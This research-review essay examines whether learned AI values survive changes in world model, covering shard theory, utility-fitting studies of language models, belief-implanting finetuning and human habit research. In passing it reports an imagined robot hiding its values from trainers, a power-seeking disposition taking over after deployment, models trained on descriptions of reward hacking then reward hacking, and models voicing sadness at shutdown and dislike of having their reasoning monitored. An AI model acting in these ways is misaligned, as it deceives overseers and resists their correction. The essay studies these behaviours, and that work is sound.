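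Most shards respond to a concept in the world model, such as juice, rather than a raw sensation, such as a patch of orange. Thoughts can also activate shards. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a disposition that becomes active when a person is thinking rudely and pushes their next thoughts to be politer. He suggests that choosing lunch and reflecting on a philosophy of life activate largely different groups of shards, which would explain why few people ask themselves whether they want to be the sort of person who likes apples.

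He and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, also discussed people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they will eat them otherwise. This makes sense if people have shards. Their desire for an Oreo is strong when the packet is in sight and weak when it isn't, so while it is out of sight, the dispositions that favour fitness can lead them to plan to keep it there. Someone with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for being fit could weigh them once and act on the answer, and would have no reason to hide the packet.

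An observer could still fit a utility representation to this person by including a cost for resisting temptation.

### Turner's diamond agent

Turner applied the theory to diamonds, the material Yudkowsky had chosen for his imaginary maximiser. Turner had the more modest aim of telling a plausible story in which fairly ordinary training methods produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He thinks an agent devoted to maximising any single quantity would be extremely hard to create. He invented many of the story's details and expects some to be wrong.

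In the story, a neural network first learns to predict a large body of text, images and other data. This gives it a world model that includes a concept of diamonds, because diamonds come up often in the data. The network then learns to control a robot by imitating recordings of people in a simulation. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them, so the concept of a diamond helps the network predict what they will do.

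Next, the trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond, and each update makes the actions that led there more likely. At this stage, the robot might be learning something else, such as a tendency to approach gems or anything shiny. The trainers therefore swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs, a small object, or something white and shiny that isn't a diamond, and penalise the robot for approaching these. A tendency that depends on the diamond concept grows because it still earns only rewards, while a tendency to approach shiny things now earns both rewards and penalties.

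Turner wants this to happen early, while the robot knows nothing about its own training. A more sophisticated robot might care about shiny objects but approach only diamonds, so that the trainers would leave its values alone. An early robot can't deceive them like this, so its behaviour in the tests reflects its actual tendencies. A few mistaken rewards do little harm. They might strengthen an irrelevant habit, such as turning round near walls, but Turner needs only a strong diamond-shard and doesn't mind if there are others.

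The trainers then set harder tasks, including mazes and simulated games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each. The robot may acquire a maze-solving shard and a chess-playing shard, but each helps only with its own kind of task. The diamond-shard helps with all of them, so it receives the most reinforcement and becomes active in more and more situations. It also begins to influence plans, because the plans that earn reward are the ones the world model predicts will end at a diamond.

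At some point the trainers offer the robot a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50 per cent chance of five. They penalise it for taking the certain diamonds and reward it for taking the gamble. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the robot learns to prefer the larger expected number, at least in choices like this one. Part of its behaviour now resembles expected-utility maximisation, although the trainers never wrote down a utility function.

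The robot also acquires a disposition to seek power for its own sake, because gaining power is useful in many tasks, and a weak disposition to seek human approval. Eventually it starts to think about its own thinking and to understand how training changes it. By then, if all has gone well, its disposition towards diamonds dominates its decisions.

### Why the value might outlast the old world model

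Turner gives two reasons to expect this disposition to survive as the robot's understanding of the world improves. The first is that it depends on a concept learned from typical examples rather than on a definition. Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser needed a rule about protons and bonds that settled in advance whether carbon-14 counted. Turner's robot is drawn strongly to typical diamonds and less strongly to doubtful cases. When it learns that atoms contain quarks, its model of the gem on the table becomes more detailed, but the gem still activates the same concept, which still activates the shard.

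*General alignment properties*, another of Turner's essays, contrasts people with a version of AIXI that values diamonds. This agent's utility function searches its fifty best hypotheses about the world for diamonds, but can recognise them only in the forms its designer thought of. If the agent came to prefer hypotheses that represented matter differently, the function could find no diamonds at all. Turner lists the ability to withstand changes of ontology among the properties we should want in an AI whatever it values, and he thinks people generally have it.

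Turner's other reason is that continued reward keeps the old concept in use, which gives it what he calls "job security". As the robot learns, it may develop strange new concepts that could replace "diamond". But the diamond-shard already leads the robot to diamonds. Each time the robot succeeds, training strengthens the concept that guided its choice much more than a rival concept that had no influence.

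A commenter on the story doubted that training works like this in very large neural networks. Each update to such a network is small and strengthens every input that would have helped to produce the rewarded behaviour. The network might therefore come to rely on many concepts that fit the rewards, whereas Turner's account requires it to build on the one that happened to come first. The commenter pointed out that Turner was in effect making a claim about ontological shifts, and found it too good to be true. Turner replied that this did not make it false, and that effective learning processes might well have such useful properties, since some people seem to have them.

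Even if Turner is right about training, the protection lasts only as long as the rewards do, and it covers only the kinds of situation in which the robot receives them. Suppose the robot's new physics divides what it used to call diamonds into two substances, and all the stones in its training were of one kind. The robot can't learn from the rewards whether the other kind matters, just as de Blanc's agent could not tell which square in the longer corridor corresponded to its old third square. But the robot would probably still approach both substances, the less familiar one more weakly, whereas an agent with an explicit utility function would need someone to supply a number.

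Turner lists "catastrophic ontological shift" among the open questions in his story. He is concerned that the robot's understanding of itself could change suddenly. For example, it might think of itself as a body moving around a room, then discover that it is a program running on many computers in a server farm. If it values being near diamonds, it would have to work out what "near" means for something with no single location. Turner expects more thought to resolve the question, but doesn't offer an answer.

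The damage need not affect all of the robot's values. Turner imagines a robot with separate tendencies to be near diamonds, see them, acquire them and produce them. Only the first depends directly on where the robot is. Even if the robot lost its concept of being near a diamond, it could still run a factory that made diamonds.

### A promise with four supports

An example with invented numbers shows how this kind of partial loss works. Suppose a woman has four dispositions that favour keeping a promise. The thought that God is watching adds 0.3 to the pull towards keeping it, and the thought of a friend's disappointment adds another 0.3. Her image of herself as reliable adds 0.2, and so does habit. She keeps a promise if the active dispositions together are stronger than the temptation to break it.

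When she has made the promise to a friend, all four dispositions are active and the total is 1.0. Then she stops believing in God. If the first disposition disappears completely, the total falls to 0.7. She still resists a temptation of 0.6, but she gives in to one of 0.8, which she would have resisted before.

If she made the promise to a stranger and no friend will hear of it, the second disposition is inactive too. Her total is then 0.7 before the loss and 0.4 after it.

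| Promise made to | Temptation | While she believes | After she stops believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 0.6 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A friend | 0.8 | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| A stranger | 0.6 | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| A stranger | 0.8 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Losing the belief changes what she does in two of the four cases. A friend who saw her only when temptations were mild would say that her values had not changed, while a stranger who did business with her might think that they had collapsed. If she had kept promises only because a stored rule gave points for pleasing God, losing the belief would have left her with no reason to keep any of them.

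The example assumes that the four dispositions don't depend on one another. But her self-image may have included being a good Christian. If that disposition fell from 0.2 to 0.1 when she lost her faith, her total for a promise to a friend would be 0.6, and a temptation of 0.65 would now be enough to make her break it. The loss could also be smaller than the example suggests. Shards respond to thoughts, and a person can imagine being watched without believing that anyone is watching. If she still did so now and then, some of the original 0.3 might remain.

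The example also assumes that strengths add up, which Pope and Turner don't claim. If the strongest single disposition decides instead, she gives in to any temptation above 0.3 even while she believes. Losing her faith then makes no difference to promises to a friend, because the friend's disappointment is just as strong as the thought of God. With a stranger, the strongest remaining disposition has a strength of 0.2, so she now gives in to a temptation of 0.25 that she used to resist. The loss is partial under either rule, but it affects different cases.

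### How learned values fail

A robot that has learned to collect coins won't crash as Wei Dai's did, but it may stop doing some things it used to do. If nothing in its new world model activates its tendency to reach for coins, it will roll past them but still avoid the dog. There may be no error message, because the robot doesn't detect any loss, and an observer might blame a faulty arm.

A disposition can also respond to the wrong things. The coin robot might have learned to reach for small round objects, which worked well in a house where most of them were coins. In a workshop, it would fill the jar with washers. This can happen even when a system has the right concept. *Predicting inductive biases of pre-trained models*, a study Pope described on AXRP, looked at language models learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models already represented this relationship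 internally, but after further training on the task, they sometimes relied instead on a shallow clue, such as how many words the two sentences shared. They got perfect scores on the training data but failed on sentences where the clue was misleading. Whether they used the real concept or the clue depended on their training examples. This supports Turner's use of sapphires and chairs, but trainers can only rule out the substitutes they think of.

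Pope accepts that learned values make poor classifiers. He mentions a positive-sentiment detector that researchers built on a language model using only 200 examples, and expects that the highest-scoring of all possible texts would be nonsense. He thinks this matters less for people because they don't try to maximise the scores in their heads. A person who cares about his friends wants to spend time with them, and would not choose brain surgery that made him feel as though he had. This defence depends on how the agent plans, because an agent that searches very widely for plans that strongly activate one of its shards may find some that do so by accident.

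Even if every disposition keeps its proper trigger, the balance between them can change. Discussions of shard theory include a toy model in which each shard has a score s, and the agent follows shard i with probability exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). If two shards both have a score of 1, the agent follows each half the time. If rewards raise the first score to 3 while the second stays at 1, the agent follows the second shard only 12 per cent of the time. If they raise the first score to 5, that falls to less than 2 per cent.

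One shard can also keep the agent from getting the reward that would reinforce another. If a man's concern for his health takes him home by a road with no sweet shop, his liking for sweets is rarely active and so is rarely reinforced. A better world model can also change which shard governs behaviour. As Turner's robot learns about markets and politics, it will notice more opportunities to gain power, so its power-seeking shard will be active more often. Turner worries that the diamond-shard might govern the robot's behaviour in training, but that the power-seeking shard might take over once people put the robot to work.

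The woman's promises could drift in this way after she loses her faith. Suppose a temptation of 0.8 leads her to break a promise to a friend, and she enjoys the result. The reward strengthens her tendency to give in, and her habit of keeping promises falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Her total is now 0.6, so she gives in to a temptation of 0.65 that she could have resisted the week before. Her beliefs haven't changed since she left the church, but her behaviour is still changing. An agent's behaviour just after a change of world model may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour a year later.

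### Is shard theory vague, or old?

Critics complain that nobody has given a precise definition of a shard, or a procedure for finding an agent's shards from a full description of the agent. Pope and Turner also leave open what form the bids take, how much each one counts and how they combine into a decision. When Filan asked Pope on AXRP whether a single shard could both suggest plans and judge them, Pope said he had no evidence for preferring one way of drawing the boundaries over another.

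Turner rejects the charge that shard theory could explain any behaviour. In experiments on obedience, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner thinks they had learned to defer around people like that man, and the situation strongly activated those dispositions. If ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas, that would count against the theory. This is a fair reply, but it does little to support shard theory in particular, since any theory on which people carry habits over to similar situations makes the same prediction.

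One reviewer also complained that nearly everything true in the theory could be found in earlier work on the predictive brain and on minds made up of many parts. He or she thought the new claims were mostly confused and worried that the new vocabulary would cut readers off from existing research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had itself presented the theory as starting from established ideas about prediction and reinforcement. A sympathetic reader saw the resemblance to older work as a point in the theory's favour. He noted that neuroscientists describe a similar competition in the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish. Regions for different behaviours send signals to a structure called the striatum, and the strongest signal determines what the fish does.

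Other critics have said that shard theory just repeats the common view of neural networks as bundles of rules of thumb. Turner thinks this misses the main idea. As he understands it, the common view treats a network as a collection of shallow statistical tricks, while he and Pope want to explain how simple dispositions link together until they amount to intelligent planning. He has also said that some people who claimed to have already had the idea didn't seem to understand it.

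Whether shard theory is original doesn't affect whether learned values survive a change of ontology. Its vagueness does matter, because it doesn't specify how dispositions combine, and the woman's behaviour after losing her faith depended on that. It would help to look inside a trained system and see whether it contains separate dispositions. Turner, tired of arguing about the theory, came to a similar conclusion and began looking for evidence in a small neural network that had learned to solve mazes.

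## Do today's trained AI systems have values of the learned, distributed kind?

During training, the maze network learned to steer a mouse to cheese that was always near the top right corner. When Turner and colleagues studied the network in 2023 with the cheese in other places, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found activity inside the network that tracked the cheese, and they could draw the mouse towards places they chose by changing that activity. The network seems to have learned two competing pulls, one towards the cheese and one towards the corner, although such a simple task leaves few values to study.

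Later work has mostly looked at language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers then train them further, or *fine-tune* them, to be useful assistants. Nobody writes a utility function into these models, so any values they have came from learning. But training could still have produced a stored rule that scores outcomes.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The best-known evidence for something like a utility function comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the two outcomes so that a habit of answering "A" would not look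 like a preference. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The difference between the means is 0.6, the square root is also 0.6, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the language model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A fitting program looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and the researchers test the result on choices they had held back.

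The fitted utilities predicted these held-back choices more accurately as the language models got larger. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The chance of such a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce one in a quarter of all triples. The utility that larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to estimate the chances themselves, as with an election.

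Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of their findings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

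### What happens when the format changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubted that answers like these reveal anything stable. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, for instance by reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

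They then retested how GPT-4o values lives from different countries. They paired 11 countries in every possible way and asked the model to rate its preference on a scale. When the scale had four points and no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the earlier study. When the scale had a fifth point meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose that point in every comparison.

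*Utility Engineering* had already addressed some related worries. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions for GPT-4o and its smaller version into other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, changed the labels and buried the questions in software logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly. They also found that a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities more accurate. On this view, a model that was indifferent between countries would have given their citizens' lives equal utilities, and GPT-4o did not.

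But all of these variations kept the forced choice, which Khan and colleagues removed. Their test of the neutral option covered only one model and one topic, so it doesn't show that every fitted preference would disappear. GPT-4o may have learned both to declare all lives equal when a neutral option is available and to lean towards some countries when it isn't. In that case it has at least two dispositions, and the format of the question determines which one shows. A single stored rule for scoring lives would probably favour the same countries in both formats.

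*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model (2026)* tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option. For delays of one to five years, models from several families often changed their answer when the options swapped places. Describing the situation differently moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. Averaging over both orders would count all the reversals as indifference. That may be correct, but it would also hide a model that had no settled way of weighing the future and just responded to the order of the options.

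### Why a good fit does not show a stored function

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models (2026)* shows how easy it is to derive utilities from a language model. Before writing each word or part of a word, the model computes a score for everything it might write next. If it must answer with a single symbol, A or B, the scores determine the probability of each answer by the same formula as in the toy model of competing shards. Economists have long used this formula, the *logit*, to model the choices of people whose utilities include a random element. The scores can therefore serve as utilities, whether one rule or many dispositions produced them.

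The formula doesn't guarantee that an outcome will keep its score when the alternative or the wording changes. In the same study, models' choices could be coherent about economic matters and still depend on economically irrelevant features of the question. The researchers also trained an open-source model to have a known attitude to risk, and their method recovered it accurately from choices the model had not seen in training, so the method can evidently measure a pattern that is there.

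A harder test is whether preferences fit together in cases outside the original list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle, three versions below it that had less of whatever made it worth choosing, and three above it that had more. After checks by people and by another AI model, they kept 100 ladders. They then asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often.

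When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. When they compared those versions with the unrelated outcomes, only 59.5 per cent of the ladders' win-rate curves rose or stayed level all the way up, averaged over 16 model configurations. In the other cases, a model chose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative, although it usually picked the better version when comparing the two directly.

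This test is strict. A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fails because of one small dip. Each ladder has six steps, so if dips were independent, a chance of about 8 per cent at each step would lower the pass rate to 60 per cent. But a model could also pass without responding to the improvements at all, by always choosing the ladder's outcome or never choosing it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but its average curve was nearly flat.

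Even so, the results don't support a simple link between size and coherence. The small, medium and standard versions of GPT-5.4 had pass rates of 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent, which rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent when the models could reason before answering. Ajayi and colleagues warn that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Pass rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average was 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species, 40 per cent for religion and 38 per cent for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from, which could plausibly give a learner conflicting values.

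### Preferences that do not affect the work

An agent that used one utility function for everything should try harder when success would bring about an outcome it valued more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. That outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version and low in the other.

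Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Across 8,400 pairs of instructions, entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The effect is therefore absent or small.

The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent of the time. The models also seem to have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, because when the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. A promised outcome could therefore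 change the work if it set off a trained aversion, while the model's fitted ranking made little or no difference.

This is hard to reconcile with a utility function that governs everything a model does. It fits better with dispositions that depend on the situation, including one that produces orderly answers when somebody asks for a preference. A model might also have a stored ranking that it uses only for explicit choices. The museum fire question in *Utility Engineering* also called for an explicit choice, although the model could answer in its own words.

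### Looking inside

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models by training *linear probes*, each of which computes a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. They trained the probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activity that the outcome's description produced. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. The researchers took this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally.

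The finding rules out the sceptical idea that the preferences form only when the model is given two options side by side. Each probe worked from a single outcome, so the activity already contained information about how the model would rank it. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. For example, it might pick up how pleasant a description sounds, which would often correlate with how much the model favours the outcome. And because the probe adds up many numbers, it could be combining separate dispositions into a total that the network never computes.

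To find out, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the choices changed with it, as Turner's group did with the cheese. If altering one internal quantity shifted preferences over kayaks, poverty and elections as the utility function predicts, that would be good evidence of a common scale of value. If each change affected only a few subjects, separate dispositions would be more likely. The probe results in *Utility Engineering* are consistent with both possibilities.

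In the same paper, the researchers did change a model's preferences by retraining it. They simulated a citizens' assembly using American census data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer as the assembly would. On questions it had not trained on, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that training can move many preferences together, but the researchers trained the model on preferences directly, whereas an ontological crisis starts with a change in beliefs.

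### Implanting a false belief

The usual way to change a language model's beliefs is *synthetic document finetuning*, which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Believe It or Not*. The researchers pick a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and write a detailed account of a world in which it is true. A language model turns this account into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then train the target model on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

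They tested 24 false claims, most of them on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, to see how deep each belief went. A model that had learned the claim about cakes had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then defend the claim against another model over four turns of debate. Beliefs learned from synthetic documents usually passed both kinds of test unless they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A false claim in the instructions often affected the model's work too, but the model tended to abandon it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* found that a later variant, which trains a model to believe whatever facts its instructions contain, worked better than instructions alone but also did not hold up against repeated objections.

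Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, and these probes usually classed the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Such a difference need not mean disbelief, since it may be a trace of the training itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong marks in a network's activity, from which simple tools can identify the subject. This is also a reason for caution about these experiments in general, because a model recently trained on thousands of documents about one claim may not be typical of models that learned the same thing gradually.

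The implanted beliefs changed what the models did, as the oven code shows, but behavior can change without a change in values. A baker who sets a different temperature because her beliefs about cakes have changed still wants a good cake. *Believe It or Not* did not measure whether the models' values had changed, and it lists normative beliefs and large systems of connected beliefs as subjects for further work.

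### Did values change along with beliefs?

Some experiments address this question more directly by changing what a model believes about itself or other AI systems. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, tends to *reward hack*, which means to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, but the models then did it more or less often depending on which documents they were trained on. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that a model can pick up a disposition from a description of how models like it behave, without being rewarded for the behaviour.

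*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them (2026)* measured behaviour more widely. The researchers told a model that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor and trained it on reactions that a particular belief, such as "I am worthless", would explain. They then tested it in other roles. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the model still chose the trained belief over equally positive or negative ones more often than chance would predict.

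The belief also affected tasks that didn't mention it. In four sets of results, models trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. The gap was only 3.9 to 7.9 points for the other two pairs of opposite beliefs, so the content of the belief mattered. Other changes looked more like a general mood, because models with any of the negative beliefs differed from those with positive ones in confidence, trust, and how readily they gave up on hard problems. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs were more willing to accept an unfair division.

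These are changes in conduct after a change of belief, and perhaps changes in values too. But it isn't clear that the belief caused them. The training consisted of reactions, so it may have taught the models to keep quiet about their needs along with the belief that explains the silence. Believing oneself worthless is also partly a value judgement, unlike believing that God exists or that matter consists of atoms.

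The gap between what models learned and what they came to favour is clearer in an experiment with claims of consciousness. *When AI Says It Feels (2026)* describes a 2026 study in which researchers fine-tuned models on text where an AI claims to be conscious. Afterwards the models expressed sadness about being shut down, disliked having their reasoning monitored, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, though none of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models, and the models stayed cooperative on practical tasks.

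The models had already learned from human writing that beings who call themselves conscious usually fear death and want privacy, so the new claim could have activated preferences already associated with it. This explanation of the result does not require a stored function that recalculated what a conscious machine should want. *Social Priors (2026)*, which implants beliefs about the people who use AI, mentions a related idea called the persona selection model, in which a language model learns many characters from its original training text and later training selects among them. A new belief could then bring in a whole character at once. That would be a more sudden change than in the case of the woman who kept her promises a little less reliably after she lost her faith, because her faith was only one of several things that supported the habit.

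*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations shifted its answers less as the questions moved further from the training material, though the training still affected its results on a separate test of gender bias. What a model already understands may also affect which dispositions it acquires next. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that teaching a model the content of its *model spec*, the document that sets out how it should behave, changed how it generalised from the alignment training that followed.

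### The missing experiment

None of these experiments replaced a model's ontology and then measured its values. According to *Social Priors*, researchers have mostly used synthetic documents to implant facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation, and claims about how AI systems behave. All of these can be stated in words the model already knows.

The closest example to a new physics is a false claim in *Believe It or Not*, that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the false law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a passage that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the passage, it could identify the law as false, so its belief depended on the task. The model's ontology hadn't changed either,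 since a universe with an inverse cube law still has masses, distances and forces. A value that referred to any of these would still have had something to refer to.

Language models may be hard to push into de Blanc's kind of crisis because fine-tuning seldom erases their old vocabulary. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim about cakes in another model, Qwen3-32B, and had it reason at length before answering. Its reasoning discussed the usual advice to bake at 350 °F, but it still settled on 450 °F. The model could still use both temperatures in its reasoning, much as a person who has learned about particles can still think in terms of tables.

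To test this properly, researchers would measure a model's preferences over a set of outcomes, train it to describe and predict the same situations with new concepts until it no longer relied on the old ones, and then measure its preferences again. Ladders like those in *Incoherent Values?* could show whether it still ranked better versions of an outcome above worse ones when the descriptions used only the new terms. The researchers would also have to observe its behaviour in tasks where nobody asked for a preference, since a model's rankings may not affect its work. If the model no longer ranked outcomes consistently, they would still need to check that it had learned the new terms well enough to recognise what it used to prefer.

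## Do people choose by one utility function or by several mechanisms?

Psychologists have run a simpler version of this experiment for more than forty years, first on rats and later on people, without changing the subject's ontology. They train the subject to do something for a reward, then change either how good the reward is or what the action leads to, and see whether the subject keeps doing it.

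### Goal-directed and cached valuation

A commuter can choose a road by picturing today's traffic on each route and judging which journey would be best. This is *goal-directed valuation*, which means choosing an act by predicting its outcome and judging how good that outcome is now. He can also take the road that has usually worked well. This is *cached valuation*, which means choosing an act by a value stored from past experience, without making a new prediction of its outcome. Caching saves effort, but the stored value doesn't change when he hears that a bridge on that road has closed. Machine learning researchers call the corresponding methods *model-based* and *model-free*. Psychologists often associate caching with habit, although many define a habit more narrowly, as a direct link between a situation and a response.

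The *outcome devaluation* test, explained in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), shows which method an animal is using. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them feel sick after eating some. Then they put the rats back with the lever but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that presses because it expects a pellet should now press less. Rats with moderate training do, but rats with a lot of training keep pressing for food they no longer want, even though both groups looked equally purposeful while they were learning.

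The effect of losing a belief depends on which method a person uses. The woman in the earlier example kept her promises partly because she thought God was watching. If she used goal-directed valuation, she predicted God's displeasure each time and judged how bad it would be. Once she stops believing, she no longer predicts it, and that reason immediately loses its force. If instead years of approval had given promise-keeping a high cached value, she would go on keeping promises, and the value would fall only as she experienced worse results from keeping them than before.

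### A game with two steps

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game to test whether people use both methods at once. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round they first chose between two options, labelled with Tibetan characters that meant nothing to them. Each option led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other option's screen the rest of the time. Either screen then offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

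The most informative rounds are those in which an unusual transition leads to a win. Suppose a player picks option A, which normally leads to the pink screen, but lands on the blue one and wins. She will pick A again if she repeats whatever won, but if she thinks about how the game works, she will switch to B, because B leads to the blue screen more often. With invented values, suppose she valued both screens at 0.4 before the win and values the blue one at 0.6 after it. Option A is now worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and option B is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54.

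The players used both caching and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In the best-fitting model, the value of each option was a weighted average of a cached value and a planned one. The median weights were 61 per cent for caching and 39 per cent for planning, but they varied a lot between players.

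These percentages may depend heavily on the instructions. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that when they explained the game in more detail, people planned most of their choices and showed little or no simple caching. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they also showed that a player who plans with a wrong picture of the game can look like someone who mixes the two methods. For example, a player who thinks her first choice affects her luck on the second screen would repeat that choice after a win because of a mistaken prediction, not a stored value.

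The balance may also depend on what the situation rewards. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment influence which method people use. So the 61 per cent probably describes only that game, as those players understood it.

### Changing the reward and changing the route

An agent could also store something in between, called the *successor representation*. For each situation, it would remember how often each later situation tends to follow, and look up the rewards of those later situations only when it makes a choice. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ after starting at s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward at s′, then the value of s is the sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′).

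Suppose door 1 leads through a corridor to a room with £10, and door 2 leads through another corridor to a room with £1. If the agent hears that someone has swapped the money, it changes R and immediately prefers door 2. Now suppose the money stays put and the agent, starting in the corridors, finds that each one leads to the other room. It has not been through the doors again, so its stored record of where they lead is out of date and it still prefers door 1. An agent that plans every step would switch to door 2 in both cases, while an agent that had only cached a value for each door would still prefer door 1.

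Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, showed 58 people short sequences of pictures that ended in rewards. After the participants had learned which starting picture was better, the researchers showed them only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the links between pictures swapped, and asked again which starting picture they preferred. Participants changed their preferences after both kinds of swap, but more after a swap of rewards, and they took longer to answer after a swap of links.

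A second experiment, in which 88 people chose routes through the rooms of a castle, showed the same pattern. In one condition, the links between rooms stayed the same, but a large new reward changed which way a person should turn halfway through the castle. People adjusted to this about as poorly as to a change of links, so poor learning of links does not fully explain their difficulty. A mixture of the successor representation and full planning could fit the results.

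Losing a religious belief resembles a change of links more than a change of rewards. The woman who stops believing would presumably still hate to displease God if there were one, but her view of where breaking a promise leads has changed. If she relies partly on a stored sense of where acts lead, she may go on feeling that lying ends badly without being able to say how. This extrapolates from games that lasted minutes and had trivial stakes, whereas she has years to think it over. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people might update this stored sense by going over events in memory or imagination. If so, the old value should fade faster in people who think hard about what their new view implies.

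### Why habits are hard to produce in people

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who, lost in thought, tries to enter his building by the door he has used for years, although he knows that it has closed for renovation. His behaviour has not changed with his belief. Most people can think of similar examples, yet psychologists have had surprising trouble producing this sort of habit in a laboratory.

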